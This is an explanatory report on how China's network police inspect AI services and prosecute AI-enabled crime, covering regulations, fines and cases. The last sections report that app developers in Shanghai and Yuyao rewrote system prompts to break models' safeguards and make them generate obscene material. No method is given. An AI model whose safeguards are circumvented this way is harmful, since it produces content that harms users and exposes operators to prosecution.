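# China's Cyber Security Bureau and the policing of AI-enabled crime

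## The bureau, the network police and how AI became their work

The Cyber Security Bureau (网络安全保卫局, or 网安局) directs the policing of computer networks within China's Ministry of Public Security. The ministry runs the country's ordinary police and has twenty-odd specialist bureaus, of which this is number eleven on the internal list. The network police (网警) look for illegal content online, inspect the companies behind websites and apps, and investigate hacking and other crimes committed through networks. In the past few years their work has also come to cover artificial intelligence, including deepfakes, fraud with cloned faces or voices, rumours written by chatbots at someone's request, and the security of AI services.

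In 1998, when about two million people in China were online, the ministry set up a Public Information Network Security Supervision Bureau (公共信息网络安全监察局), building on a smaller office that had handled computer security since the 1980s. Around 2008 the ministry gave the bureau its present name. English translations of that name differ. Yang (2023), in *Police step up efforts to crack down on hacking*, writes "cybersecurity protection bureau", while other reporters call the same office the Cybersecurity Bureau.

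### Leadership and structure

At least two heads of the bureau have risen to senior posts in the ministry. Lin Rui became a vice-minister less than five months after taking over the bureau, according to Zheng in *China's new cybersecurity chief takes aim at identity theft*. A later director, Wang Yingwei, has a doctorate in applied mathematics and reported to Lin, an unnamed source told Zheng for *Big data expert takes over as China's new cybersecurity chief*. Tan Quan came from Beijing's police, where he worked early on in controlling dangerous goods. A timeline in Caixin Global's *China Appoints Cybersecurity Chief Tan Quan as Assistant Public Security Minister* (2025), which the outlet labels as AI-generated, lists him as director by May 2024 and as assistant minister from October 23, 2025. He has since left the ministry, and in July 2026 he became a vice-mayor of Chongqing, a province-level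 city of some 30 million people, according to 财新网's *人事观察｜55岁公安部原部长助理谭权升任重庆副市长* (2026). It is not clear who directs the bureau now.

Below the ministry, each level of government has its own network police. A provincial public security department has a network security corps (总队), a city bureau has a detachment (支队), and a county or urban district has a brigade (大队) or, in small places, a few officers. Names vary. Daqing, an oil city in the north-east, has a network police sub-bureau with its own case investigation brigade. *党旗在基层一线高高飘扬｜守护网络安全的“幕后卫士”* (杨 and 孙, 2026), a profile of the sub-bureau's deputy head, Jia Xiaoliang, describes him patrolling the internet from a dedicated computer, then going upstairs to discuss cases with the investigators. The profile marks a Communist Party award, so its totals (more than 570 cases, more than 1,200 suspects) are meant to flatter him. It is more useful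 on how the levels work together. In 2019 Jia's team broke up a business built on "cat pools", devices that let one operator control many phone numbers at once, and the ministry then promoted the team's methods across the country.

Each local unit has two superiors, an arrangement called dual leadership. Under State Council regulations of 2006, the ministry leads police work nationwide, while each local force works under the government of its own province, city or county. Campaigns, technical standards and many case leads come from higher-level police. Money and staff come mostly from the local government, which also has a large say in who runs the force. For example, the standing committee of Chongqing's own legislature made Tan the city's police chief on July 31, 2026, according to 重庆市人大常委会's *重庆市人民代表大会常务委员会公告〔六届〕第147号* (2026). As a vice-mayor, he also sits in the city government that his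 police answer to. So when the ministry orders inspections of AI services, the order goes to officers who also answer to a local government that may have an AI industry to protect.

### The older powers

The police had grounds to inspect an AI company well before any rule mentioned AI. The People's Police Law of 1995 makes the police responsible for supervising the security of computer information systems. In 1994 the State Council had ordered a scheme for grading these systems, usually called the Multi-Level Protection System in English, and the ministry issued detailed rules for it in 2007.

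An operator grades each of its networks from level 1 to level 5 by how much harm would follow if the network failed or an intruder got in. At level 1, the harm would be limited to the interests of particular people or firms. At level 3, it would seriously damage social order or the public interest, or do some damage to national security. At level 5, it would do exceptionally serious damage to national security. Under the ministry's 2020 guidance, which Stanford's DigiChina project translated into English (*Translation*, 2020), operators of networks at level 2 and above must file their grade with the police, who check the papers and issue a certificate. From level 3 upwards, they must also hire an approved assessor every year and give the police the report, and a new network must pass an assessment before it goes live. The police also supervise the assessors. A company that offers a chatbot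 runs a network, so it falls under the scheme whatever its model does.

The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, made the grading scheme a statutory duty. Under the law, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, plans and coordinates, while the police, the telecoms ministry and others supervise within their own remits. Legislators last amended the law on October 28, 2025, with effect from January 1, 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. The amendment added the law's first article on AI, which pairs support for research with ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision, as 张 explains in *构建多方协同治理格局 合力共筑网络安全屏障*. The AI article in the law doesn't assign any of this to a particular agency, and the police's specific powers over AI are set out in lower-level departmental rules.

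One of those rules predates the AI boom. In 2018 the Cyberspace Administration and the ministry jointly required security self-assessments from online services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. The services had to send their reports to the local Cyberspace Administration office and the local police. In March 2021 the two agencies used this rule to call in eleven companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, over voice-chat apps and deepfake technology.

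### Three sets of AI rules

The Cyberspace Administration, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security issued the deep synthesis provisions in November 2022, and they took effect on January 10, 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the rules' term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound or video, including deepfakes. Providers must check their users' real identities, keep logs, and prominently label content that might mislead the public. The police can inspect these services within their remit, and providers and their technology suppliers must cooperate and give inspectors the data and technical help they need. If the authorities find a sizeable information security risk, they can order the company to suspend new posts, new accounts or other functions. The police punish conduct that breaks the public order laws.

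Seven agencies issued the interim measures on generative AI in July 2023: the same three, plus the national planning commission, the education and science ministries and the broadcasting regulator. The measures have applied since August 15, 2023 to services for the public in mainland China. They do not cover models that a company or laboratory keeps for its own use. The police are one of many authorities involved, but an inspecting authority can now demand more detail than before. It can require the provider to explain the source, size and type of its training data, how people labelled it, and how the algorithm works. A provider that finds a user doing something illegal must warn or restrict the user, keep the records and report to the authority concerned, which in fraud cases will usually be the police.

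In March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and the broadcasting regulator issued the labelling measures, which took effect on September 1, 2025. AI-generated content now needs a label that people can see or hear, and files also need a hidden label in the metadata with the provider's name or code and a number for the item. A user may ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then log who received it and keep that log for at least six months. The measures ban maliciously removing, forging or hiding labels but contain no penalties of their own, so the police and the other agencies punish breaches under existing law. The measures probably help investigators most with tracing, because intact metadata leads to a company whose logs lead to an account, though this may not work if someone has screenshotted or re-encoded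 the file.

The Cyberspace Administration is the first-listed issuer of all three, and the ministry is a co-signatory. Interim measures on human-like AI interaction services, such as companion chatbots, followed in mid-July 2026, according to 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026). MLex's *China expands police cybersecurity inspections of data, algorithms under new rules* (2026) reported that the ministry also issued its own inspection rules in the summer of 2026, Order No. 176, which bring algorithms more explicitly within police inspections.

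### Who does what

A company must complete filing (备案) with the Cyberspace Administration before it offers a generative AI model to the public. The developer applies through the provincial office with a security assessment and test results, and receives a filing number if the regulator accepts them. A company that builds a public service on another company's filed model, for instance by calling it through a programming interface, needs only registration (登记), a simpler procedure with the local office. The police run neither procedure, but lodging a network's security grade with them is also called 备案, and a company that has completed one kind of 备案 still needs the other.

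The agencies' roles are less distinct after launch. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes the authorities' powers as overlapping and the Cyberspace Administration's usual style as soft: informal inquiries, private talks, site visits, orders to fix problems and occasional penalties. The network police do much of the same work. Local units combine "online patrol" with "offline checks" of the big platforms, and they tested more than 1,500 AI applications in roughly the first half of 2026, according to 北京日报's *公安部：发现整改百万余个网络安全隐患* (2026).

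In their introduction to the 2020 guidance, DigiChina's Graham Webster and Paul Triolo argued that the ministry had never fully handed its cybersecurity work to the Cyberspace Administration or become its subordinate, and that it was gaining ground. Later evidence on which agency has more power is mixed. The ministry announced Order No. 176 in a statement carried by the state news agency's website, 新华网's *公安机关深入开展“护网—2026”专项工作 全力强化网络空间安全保护和综合治理* (2026). It described the order as a product of the "unified leadership" of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Party body whose office is the Cyberspace Administration. But the draft cybercrime law, reproduced in NPC Observer's *网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）* (2026), gives the police the lead on cybercrime and requires the Cyberspace Administration, among other departments, to work closely with them.

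The ministry also divides the work internally, and its Criminal Investigation Bureau leads on telecom and online fraud, including fraud that uses AI. The bureau's director, Jiang Guoli, answered on AI crime at a State Council press conference on July 24, 2026. *开局起步“十五五”｜公安机关采取多种措施打击整治“利用新技术实施犯罪* (2026), published on the state broadcaster's website, 央视网, reports that he described thieves who forge identities to get into company and government systems, swindlers who pose as acquaintances or authority figures, and people who use AI tools to produce rumours. The network police routinely handle intrusion and rumours, so Jiang was speaking for more than his own bureau.

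Whichever unit takes a case, it can be handled as an administrative or a criminal matter. In an administrative case, the police or another agency can impose a warning, a fine, a closure or a short detention without a criminal trial. Police detention under this process lasts at most 15 days for one violation, or 20 for several together. The person can contest the penalty afterwards through administrative review or a lawsuit, and does not receive a criminal conviction. In a criminal case, the police investigate and may detain the suspect, but prosecutors decide on formal arrest and charges, and only a court can convict.

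Whether a case is handled administratively or criminally often depends more on how serious the act is than on what kind of act it is. In Kunming, a man named Liu wrote a script to attack home servers of one brand and took information from them, and the police gave him an administrative penalty, 新华网 reported. In Yuncheng, Shanxi province, police suspect four people of taking data from company systems and turning stolen passwords and gift cards into money. They are under criminal compulsory measures, a term that covers bail as well as detention, according to 张 (2026), in *公安部网安局发布依法严厉打击黑客犯罪10起典型案例*. The police classify both cases as illegally obtaining computer system data. A company that neglects its security duties normally faces administrative action first. The neglect can become a crime if the company ignores an order to correct it and serious consequences follow.

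The bureau looks more like a headquarters for the ministry's work against AI crime, while thousands of officers below it, whom local governments also command, do most of the operational work. The Yuncheng case is one of ten, involving 79 suspects in total, that the bureau published on November 30, 2026. In another, a group in Mianyang, Sichuan, allegedly broke into a company's AI servers and sold access keys to the computing power. In all ten, a local network police unit solved the case and the local force took the measures against the suspects. The bureau may still have helped. Jia's team in Daqing once made 181 arrests in a fraud case with simultaneous raids in eight cities across six provinces, and it is hard to see how a city unit could do that without help from higher authorities. Jiang's bureau is the headquarters for cases of fraud with a cloned face or voice.

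## How the police inspect a generative AI service

The police inspect AI services under Order No. 176, the ministry's Measures on the supervision and inspection of cyberspace security, in force since October 1, 2026. The order applies to network operators, data processors and personal information processors, and a company with a public chatbot is usually all three. The ministry announced it on August 7 in a statement that 新华网 published as *公安部发布《公安机关网络空间安全监督检查办法》* (2026). The order replaces rules from 2018, which DigiChina's *Regulations on Internet Security Supervision and Inspection by Public Security Bodies* (2018) gives in English. The old rules covered internet service providers and organisations that used networks, and dealt mainly with cybersecurity duties. China has since passed separate laws on data security and personal information, which the ministry gave as its reason for the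 update.

The ministry's statement outlines the final order. The consultation draft, 公安部's *公安机关网络空间安全监督检查办法（征求意见稿）* (2025), gives more detail on procedure. The ministry took comments on the draft until December 28, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Public Security closes consultation on draft Measures*. The draft and the final order both have 23 articles, but the ministry changed some of the rules.

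### Choosing whom to inspect

Under the draft, the police of the county or district where a company mainly does business normally carry out the visit, and a higher-level force can take over if necessary. The 2018 rules and the draft both gave priority to services less than a year old, companies that had had a security incident or a crime in the past two years, and companies already penalised for neglecting their duties. The ministry appears to have dropped the first criterion, which would have covered a large share of AI services, from the final order. The Cyberspace Administration had 2,200 services on its two lists by October 31, 2026, including 357 added in the previous two months, according to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

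### Tests from a distance

An inspection can begin with an online patrol, in which officers look through what a service publishes, scan its systems for known weaknesses, or run a review capability test, which checks whether the service catches prohibited content. For a chatbot, this test presumably means sending prompts that it ought to refuse and reading the answers. The draft required the police to tell the company the time and scope of a review capability test beforehand, but it did not say how many days ahead, and it did not require notice of a scan. A company that knows the date can tighten its filters, so an announced test probably shows how well the filters can work more than how well they usually work. If officers find a risk during the patrol, they check it offline.

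Penetration testing goes further than a scan because the testers try to break in as an attacker would. Under the final order, only police at prefecture-level city level or above may organise such tests remotely. This is stricter than the 2018 rules, which let police at county level or above look for vulnerabilities remotely. The draft also required advance notice, prohibited disruption of the company's systems, and exempted critical information infrastructure from remote tests.

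The police can hire outside security firms to help. This is sensitive for an AI company because a successful break-in might expose users' conversations or the model itself. The draft required the police to vet the firms and people who took part in penetration tests. Afterwards, the firms had to hand over what they had collected, or delete it if the police told them to.

### The visit

At least two officers must come, with their police identity cards and a written inspection notice from a police force at county level or higher. The draft kept this rule from 2018. The police issue the notice themselves, so they do not need a court's permission. They may enter offices and server rooms, question the person in charge or the security managers, read and copy information related to the inspection, and check how the protective measures are running. The draft added on-site penetration tests to these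 powers.

The draft also required the police to visit operators of networks at level 3 or above once a year. The final order dropped this duty and instead limits routine inspections to one a year. The police conduct separate special inspections around major events, when they also look at emergency plans and risk assessments.

The draft listed eleven items for officers to check. Many were already in the 2018 rules, such as security policies, user registration records and logs, defences against viruses and intrusions, measures against prohibited content, the network's security grade, and help for police investigations. The draft added data protection, the repair of known vulnerabilities and the governance of algorithms. Officers would check whether the company takes responsibility for the security of its algorithms and has management rules and technical controls for "algorithm recommendation".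 Chinese rules count generative models as a type of recommendation algorithm, so these checks would cover them.

The officers write a record of the visit and sign it with the company's responsible person or security manager. The company can explain any objections. If it refuses to sign, the officers note the refusal. After a remote test, only the officers and any outside technicians sign, which gives the company less chance to contest the findings at that stage.

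### From a letter to a penalty

If officers find a risk that is not yet a violation, they can send the company an advisory letter. The letter isn't a penalty, but a company that ignored one would find it hard to claim later that it didn't know about the risk. Under the draft, city-level police could also write to the industry's regulator, and provincial police could publish a general warning without naming any company.

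For a larger risk or an incident, the police can call in the company's legal representative or head for a formal interview, and the company must then fix the problem. The Cybersecurity Law reserves this step for authorities at provincial level or above. The draft also let county police do it where data or personal information was at stake.

A violation leads to an order to correct it, a warning, a fine or, in serious cases, suspension or closure. Under the 2018 rules, the police had to re-inspect within three working days of the deadline for corrections and give the result within three more. The draft set no such deadlines, so a company could wait longer to learn whether it had passed.

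### Overlap and access

Companies may face similar questions from several inspectors. In *基于行政执法责任界分的生成式人工智能内容安全监管研究*, 盛小宝, 刘晋名 and 姚迁 (2026) found that the network police, the Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry had unclear and overlapping duties in supervising AI content, and that this weakened supervision. They recommended defining each agency's duties first and then building ways to share information. All three work at the Ministry of Public Security's Third Research Institute, so the criticism comes from within the police system.

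To coordinate inspections, the ministry requires the police to tell the Cyberspace Administration and the industry's regulator before visiting companies in a regulated industry. The agencies should also inspect jointly as far as possible. The draft did not require advance notice and asked for joint inspections only where circumstances allowed. The ministry also encourages online patrols because they disturb businesses less. These measures should reduce duplicate visits, but each agency keeps its existing powers, and the phrase "as far as possible" gives local police wide discretion to inspect alone.

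The police's wide access to company systems is harder to defend. The ministry points to the duty to keep state secrets, trade secrets, private matters and personal information confidential, and to the legal liability of officers who abuse their powers. The draft also limited the use of inspection material to cyberspace security. But this limit may not keep much from criminal investigators, since the draft's stated purposes included preventing cybercrime, and the same local units handle both inspections and criminal investigations. The draft contained no outside check on how officers use what they copy.

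### What inspectors found in 2026

In the first half of 2026, the police carried out more than 600 inspections of AI services and took more than 30 enforcement actions, according to *公安部：上半年共侦办利用AI工具生成网络谣言案件170余起* (王, 2026). That is about one action for every twenty inspections. The actions included warnings, orders to correct and shutdowns, but the ministry did not give a number for each. The low rate might mean that most services complied with the rules, or that the police settled most problems informally, since the ministry said it monitors large models for risks and tells their operators what to fix. The police carried out all the inspections under the 2018 rules.

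On December 6, the Cyber Security Bureau published its conclusions from the year's inspections of filed and registered models and services, in a statement carried by 每经网 as *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026). The bureau found that most operators still focused their protective efforts on getting the model to "say fewer wrong things". They lacked verifiable controls over what happens to the model's output, how data moves and what it is for. The bureau gave no figures, so the size of that majority and the seriousness of the gaps are unclear.

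Operators with limited budgets have good reason to put the content filter first, because the police themselves test for prohibited content and treat failures there severely. *北京市公安局网络安全管理行政处罚裁量基准*, a Beijing police penalty scale that predates the 2026 fines, puts neglect of ordinary security duties in the lowest class of harm and failure to deal with prohibited content in the highest.

The bureau made three recommendations:

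- **Filing does not prove security.** A company that calls a filed model is a service provider in its own right, and must complete its own registration and security assessment.
- **Rules and equipment have to be in use.** The bureau called unused security equipment and unenforced policies the most common false appearance of compliance.
- **Controls should come earlier and cover the whole system.** Companies should recognise and block high-risk requests, check the purpose of sensitive questions, label output, grade outside data sources by risk, and keep records that show where data came from and why they used it. They should also fix ordinary software flaws, and not use the novelty of AI as an excuse for neglecting them.

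### A chatbot on another firm's model

Suppose a company in Guangzhou launches a public chatbot that answers questions about renting a flat. The chatbot sends each question to another firm's model through a programming interface and adds information from the company's own database of leases. The model's developer has completed filing, but the chatbot company must still do several things itself.

A company that builds its service on another firm's model must register the service and, if its network is graded level 2 or above, file that grade with the police. It must show the model's name and its filing or registration number prominently in the app or on its product page. It also needs its own security assessment. If the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, the company must also file its algorithm within ten working days of launch, according to 广州市工业和信息化局's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*.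 Many companies build on other firms' models. 国家网信办 counted 224 new registrations in September and October 2026, compared with 133 new filings.

GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard for generative AI services in force since November 1, 2025, covers training data, models and security measures, and has an annex on how to assess them. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, which is not binding in itself. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated the standard under the title *Cybersecurity Technology*. In its introduction to the translation, CSET doubted how far the authorities could enforce the stricter parts, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies replace their models.

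Officers would probably start with the registration and the assessment, then ask for the network logs, which the Cybersecurity Law requires companies to keep for at least six months. They would want the emergency plan, the name of the person responsible for security, and proof that the company fixes vulnerabilities and handles complaints. Because of the bureau's December findings, they might also ask where the leases came from, whether the tenants' names are still in them, and what data goes to the model's developer.

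A company might have a written policy that an employee reviews flagged answers every week, but no record of any review. In the bureau's view, a policy that a company cannot prove it carried out has no value in an inspection and may become evidence of mismanagement. The policy could then leave the company worse off, because it shows that managers knew what they ought to do. A dated list of reviews, with the problems found and the fixes made, would protect the company much better than a longer policy.

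The fines below come from the Cybersecurity Law, with amendments effective January 2026, as translated by CSET in *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026).

| Stage | Neglect of security duties (yuan) | Failure to deal with prohibited content (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| First finding | Warning, and possibly 10,000–50,000 | Warning, and possibly 50,000–500,000 |
| Refusal to correct | 50,000–500,000 | 500,000–2 million |
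| Severe consequences, such as a large data leak | 500,000–2 million | No separate band |
| Exceptionally severe consequences | 2 million–10 million | 2 million–10 million |

The second band also applies if neglect of security duties causes harm, or if a content failure is serious. The authorities can also fine responsible managers, up to 1 million yuan in the worst cases. For content failures in the second band or above, they can also suspend the business or close the app. The content article is written for material that users publish, but the police would probably apply it to a chatbot's answers too, because the interim measures on generative AI refer breaches to the Cybersecurity Law.

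Before 2026, an ordinary company that neglected its security duties got only a warning at first, and the maximum fine under the same article was 100,000 yuan. The police can now fine a company the first time they find a violation, and the maximum is 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million).

In this example, missing logs and reviews the company cannot prove it carried out would most likely bring an order to correct and a warning, perhaps with a fine of up to 50,000 yuan. The company might escape a penalty if this was its first offence, the harm was minor and it fixed the problems promptly. Beijing's scale includes this exemption, and the amended law keeps it. The scale also forbids fining the same act twice, which gives some protection to a company with several inspectors. If someone stole the lease database and thousands of tenants' details leaked, the fine could start at 500,000 yuan.

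### The draft cybercrime law

The Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law, which the ministry published for comment in early 2026, would give the police the lead on cybercrime (article 4) and give AI companies duties closer to policing. Under article 40, providers of AI generation services would have to detect and block the use of their services to make or spread rumours, or to insult or defame people. Article 41 would require internet information services and makers of smart devices to look for unlabelled AI-generated content and label it or take other action, such as removing it.

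Article 42 of the draft goes furthest, as it would require AI providers to detect and stop users who commit crimes with their services or generate malicious code in bulk, keep the records, and report to the police and other authorities. The interim measures already require providers to act on illegal use that they discover. The draft would also require them to look for it, which they can hardly do without monitoring what users ask. Companies would also have to assess the risk of criminal use before launching new technology. Article 5 scales these duties to a company's type, size and capabilities, so the rental chatbot might not need the systems that a large developer would.

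Article 51 would require network operators to provide technical interfaces, decryption and other help when the police or state security agencies investigate crimes or terrorism, or protect national security. The ministry would work out the details with other departments. The current Cybersecurity Law requires "technical support and assistance" but does not mention decryption.

Under article 60, a company that failed in any of these duties could receive a warning or a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. In serious cases the fine would rise to as much as 5 million yuan, the company could face suspension or closure, and responsible individuals could be fined up to 200,000 yuan. The Cybersecurity Law's maximum fine is higher, but it applies only after exceptionally severe consequences. Under the draft, a company could in principle be fined 5 million yuan for poor monitoring before anyone was harmed.

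None of this is in force. 王 reported that at the press conference on July 24, 2026, the ministry was still "actively advancing" the legislation. It was also studying a security review system for AI and safety standards for AI-written code and synthetic images.

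## How an AI crime case goes from discovery to punishment

Chinese criminal law has no general offence of misusing AI, so the police rely on existing offences. They treat a cloned face on a video call as a means of fraud, a generated picture of a flood as a false disaster report, and a chatbot that writes pornography as a way of making obscene material. 高建新, 孙锦平, 蔡瑜坤 and colleagues (2025), in *人工智能犯罪与我国对策研究*, counted 1,071 main types of case in the laws and rules that the police enforce, and judged that 214 of them could involve AI. All of them work for Beijing's police, 高 as a deputy head of the force and 蔡 as a deputy commander of its network security corps.

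### Discovery

Fraud victims usually go to the police themselves, and the first hour matters most because thieves move the money quickly. In 2024 a resident of Kunshan, near Shanghai, reported losing 980,000 yuan. The local police's AI team traced the money within ten minutes, and officers intercepted 500,000 yuan and caught nine suspects, according to China Daily's *Rise of AI presents dual challenges on security front* (2024).

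Other cases start with a report from a bystander. In Jinhua, Zhejiang province, a fan of Chinese comics told the police that accounts in an online group were offering obscene images made to order. The police detained eight people, according to *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI* (Cao, 2026). Officers also find cases while patrolling online. In Chongqing's Wanzhou district, they noticed that a user named Yu kept posting videos of supposed scam compounds in Myanmar, which Yu had stitched together from unrelated footage. Cases also come from AI companies, which must report illegal use that they discover.

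The police also try to catch fraud before the victim pays. 王 reported that at the July 2026 press conference, the ministry described models that detect warning signs. These include frequent video calls from strangers, calls in which the caller stays silent and records, repeated retrieval of someone's face images in a short time, and video requests from abroad. The silent calls are presumably a way to collect a voice for cloning. When enough of these signs accumulate, the system alerts the local police, who contact the person and try to talk them out of paying. The ministry did not give a false-alarm rate, and a student abroad who calls home from a new number would show some of the same signs.

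People can also check a suspicious video, recording or picture in the national anti-fraud app, which looks for traces of AI generation. The app is most useful to people who already have doubts, because a victim who believes a friend is on the line has no reason to open it.

### Which police take the case

The type of crime usually decides which unit takes the case. Deciding which area's police should take it is harder, because more than one force can qualify. Under joint rules that the Supreme People's Court, the national prosecutors' office and the ministry issued in 2022, police can take an online crime case if the suspect acted in their area, or if the victim was, the server is or the service provider is based there. The first force to accept the case usually keeps it, and the forces' common superior settles disputes.

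This flexibility lets a victim report to the nearest station, but it also lets a distant police force pursue a company to collect fines and confiscate money. Chinese critics call this practice "distant-water fishing", and an AI service with users in every province is an easy target. The ministry tightened its rules on cross-province cases against companies in 2025.

### Proving what is synthetic and who made it

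The police often don't need to prove that AI was involved. A false earthquake report is false whether a person or an AI wrote it, and fraud requires deception but no particular tool. Technical proof matters when a suspect insists that footage is real, blames someone else for it, or argues that the model behaved in a way nobody intended.

Even when investigators use a hidden label to find an account, they must still connect the account to a person through identity checks, payments, and the prompts and source pictures on a seized phone or computer. A result from the anti-fraud app can start an inquiry, but a court would want a forensic report that explains how the examiner reached the conclusion. 高 and colleagues saw this as a weak point, describing many algorithms as black boxes and generated content as hard to trace. They wanted compulsory labelling standards partly so that forensic conclusions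 could be explained in court.

When a service has produced hundreds of thousands of items, examiners cannot check them all. In Yuyao, Zhejiang province, six developers ran a service that generated more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones. Examiners checked all the animated images and a random sample of 12,500 stills. They classed more than 9,000 of the sampled stills and more than 5,000 of the animated images as obscene, according to 法治日报's *训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026).

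### Days or years

The main thresholds come from the Criminal Law, the top court's interpretations of it, the Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law, and the Public Security Administration Punishments Law, whose revised version took effect on January 1, 2026. Minor cases can end in a fine or in a shorter detention than the table lists.

| Conduct | Administrative detention | Up to three years in prison | Longer terms |
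|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud by phone or internet | 10–15 days | From 3,000 yuan | 3–10 years from 30,000 yuan; 10 years to life from 500,000 yuan |
| Illegally obtaining or selling personal information | 10–15 days | From 50, 500 or 5,000 records, depending on sensitivity, or 5,000 yuan in gains | 3–7 years, generally at ten times those figures |
| Spreading false information | 5–10 days | False reports of danger, epidemics, disasters or police incidents that seriously disrupt public order | 3–7 years for serious consequences |
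| Making or spreading obscene material for profit | 10–15 days | From 200 pictures or texts, or 10,000 yuan in gains | 3–10 years at five times those figures; 10 years to life at 25 times |
| Helping others' online crime | 10–15 days if the crime is fraud | From three recipients of help, or 10,000 yuan in gains | None |

The police have the most discretion over rumours, because "seriously disrupt" has no numerical threshold. The rumour offence covers only four kinds of false report. For other rumours, the police can use defamation, which becomes a crime at 5,000 views or 500 reposts, or "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a broad public order offence with a normal maximum of five years in prison.

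The helping offence matters most to people who sell tools. Someone who sells face-swapping software commits it only if they know that buyers use the software for crime. Investigators can infer this knowledge from signs such as an abnormal price or efforts to avoid detection. A seller who plans a fraud with the buyer is an accomplice and faces the much heavier penalties for fraud.

In a criminal case, the police can hold a suspect for up to 37 days before prosecutors must decide on formal arrest. Prosecutors can later change the charge, and the court can convict the defendant of a different offence from the one charged. Judges usually reduce the sentence for a confession, a minor role or repayment.

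### The Baotou video call

On April 20, 2023, a man surnamed Guo, the legal representative of a technology company in Fuzhou, received a WeChat video call from someone who looked and sounded like a friend. The caller said he was bidding for a project and needed to pay 4.3 million yuan through Guo's company account. He sent a screenshot as proof that he had already transferred the money to the company, and Guo sent it on in two payments. Guo discovered the fraud when he called his real friend.

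Police in Baotou, about 1,800 kilometres away in Inner Mongolia, worked with the bank to stop about 3.37 million yuan. They apparently became involved because the receiving account was in Baotou. Police were still trying to recover the other 931,600 yuan when China Daily reported the case.

The case falls under ordinary fraud law. The unrecovered money alone is well above 500,000 yuan, so a conviction would normally mean at least ten years in prison. But China Daily reported no arrest, charge or trial. The case became famous as a warning about AI, although the public evidence that AI was used is mainly Guo's account that he had recognised the face and voice. A court could convict the fraudsters without deciding whether they used AI.

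### The Hangzhou photographs

In Hangzhou, a group used AI to animate photographs of faces to pass face recognition. Many apps ask users to blink or turn their heads to show that a live person is in front of the camera, and an animated photograph can imitate these movements.

A face is personal information, so collecting or buying the photographs can be a crime by itself. The top court's 2017 interpretation doesn't list face data in any of its three classes, so it is open to argument whether the threshold is 500 photographs or 5,000. The group can face heavier charges for what it does next. Breaking into accounts to copy data is a computer crime, while emptying them is often theft, because the group tricks the software and the owner never agrees to pay. It is not clear which offences prosecutors charged in Hangzhou, or whether a court has ruled.

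According to 高 and colleagues, besides making arrests for this kind of crime, the police worked with state laboratories to test the face recognition in messaging, gaming and financial apps, and weak systems were then upgraded. These upgrades probably prevent more crime than prosecuting one group, because others can use the same trick until the app's owner fixes the app.

### Huang's police officers

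A man surnamed Huang, from Guangxi in southern China, used AI to make interviews with people in police uniform and posted them as promotional videos to attract more viewers for his business. The Cyber Security Bureau published the case on June 15, 2026, and the local police gave him "administrative penalties", according to Global Times' *Authorities release typical cases in crackdown on online rumors* (2026). Global Times did not specify the penalties or the article of law the police applied.

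The bureau presented the case as rumour-mongering, so the likely basis is the public order article on spreading rumours, which would mean at most ten days' detention and a fine of up to 1,000 yuan. Another article sets heavier penalties for people who pose as officials to cheat others, but Huang's officers were invented characters in an advertisement. Prosecution would have been difficult because there were no reports that the videos raised a false alarm about a disaster or a crime, or that any customer lost money. If customers had paid for something worthless because they trusted the uniforms, the police could have investigated fraud.

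The police said Huang had damaged their credibility, so they were the injured party, and they also investigated the case and set the penalty. Huang could contest the penalty, but a person facing a few days' detention has little time or reason to do so.

### The AI companion app

Alien Chat was a companion app that connected users to an overseas language model. It launched in June 2023 and had about 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom paid more than 3.63 million yuan in total for memberships. In April 2024, after a user complained, police in Shanghai detained two of the people behind it, and the app shut down.

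The Xuhui district police took a random sample of 150 paying users and read 12,495 of their chats. They classed 3,618 chats, or 29%, as obscene, and 141 of the users had at least one, according to the first-instance judgment as reported in 扬子晚报's *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026). The sample doesn't show how common obscene chats were among the roughly 92,000 users who didn't pay.

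The authorities had trouble naming the crime. 刘 (2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, traced how the accusation against the main developer changed:

| Stage | Offence |
|---|---|
| Police open the case | Illegal use of information networks |
| Police detain him | Making obscene material for profit |
| Prosecutors approve arrest | Making and disseminating it, and illegal use of networks |
| Police send the file to prosecutors | Making it, and illegal use of networks |
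| Prosecutors charge him | Disseminating it |
| First-instance court, September 2025 | Making it |
| Appeal court, December 2026 | Making and disseminating it |

The first court sentenced one man to four years and the other to one and a half. At the appeal hearing on January 14, 2026, the judges adjourned to consider whether experts should explain the technology. They held a second hearing on May 21 and ruled on December 3. Both sentences stayed the same under the new conviction. "Making" and "disseminating" fall under the same article and carry the same penalties, and a court cannot lengthen a sentence when only the defendants appeal.

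### When a provider answers for its users

The case against the developers rests on the first court's finding that they wrote and rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything, to get past the model's moral limits. This allowed the model to produce obscene content continuously. The developers also promoted the app with a chart of popular characters and rewards for the people who wrote them.

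The Yuyao court gave a fuller version of this argument in a case that ended in 2026. The six defendants had also broken a model's safeguards, and they sold sexual chats and images to users of an overseas platform. They argued that users chose the characters and typed the instructions. The court answered that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had "substantive control" over the output. It sentenced them to terms of three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed.

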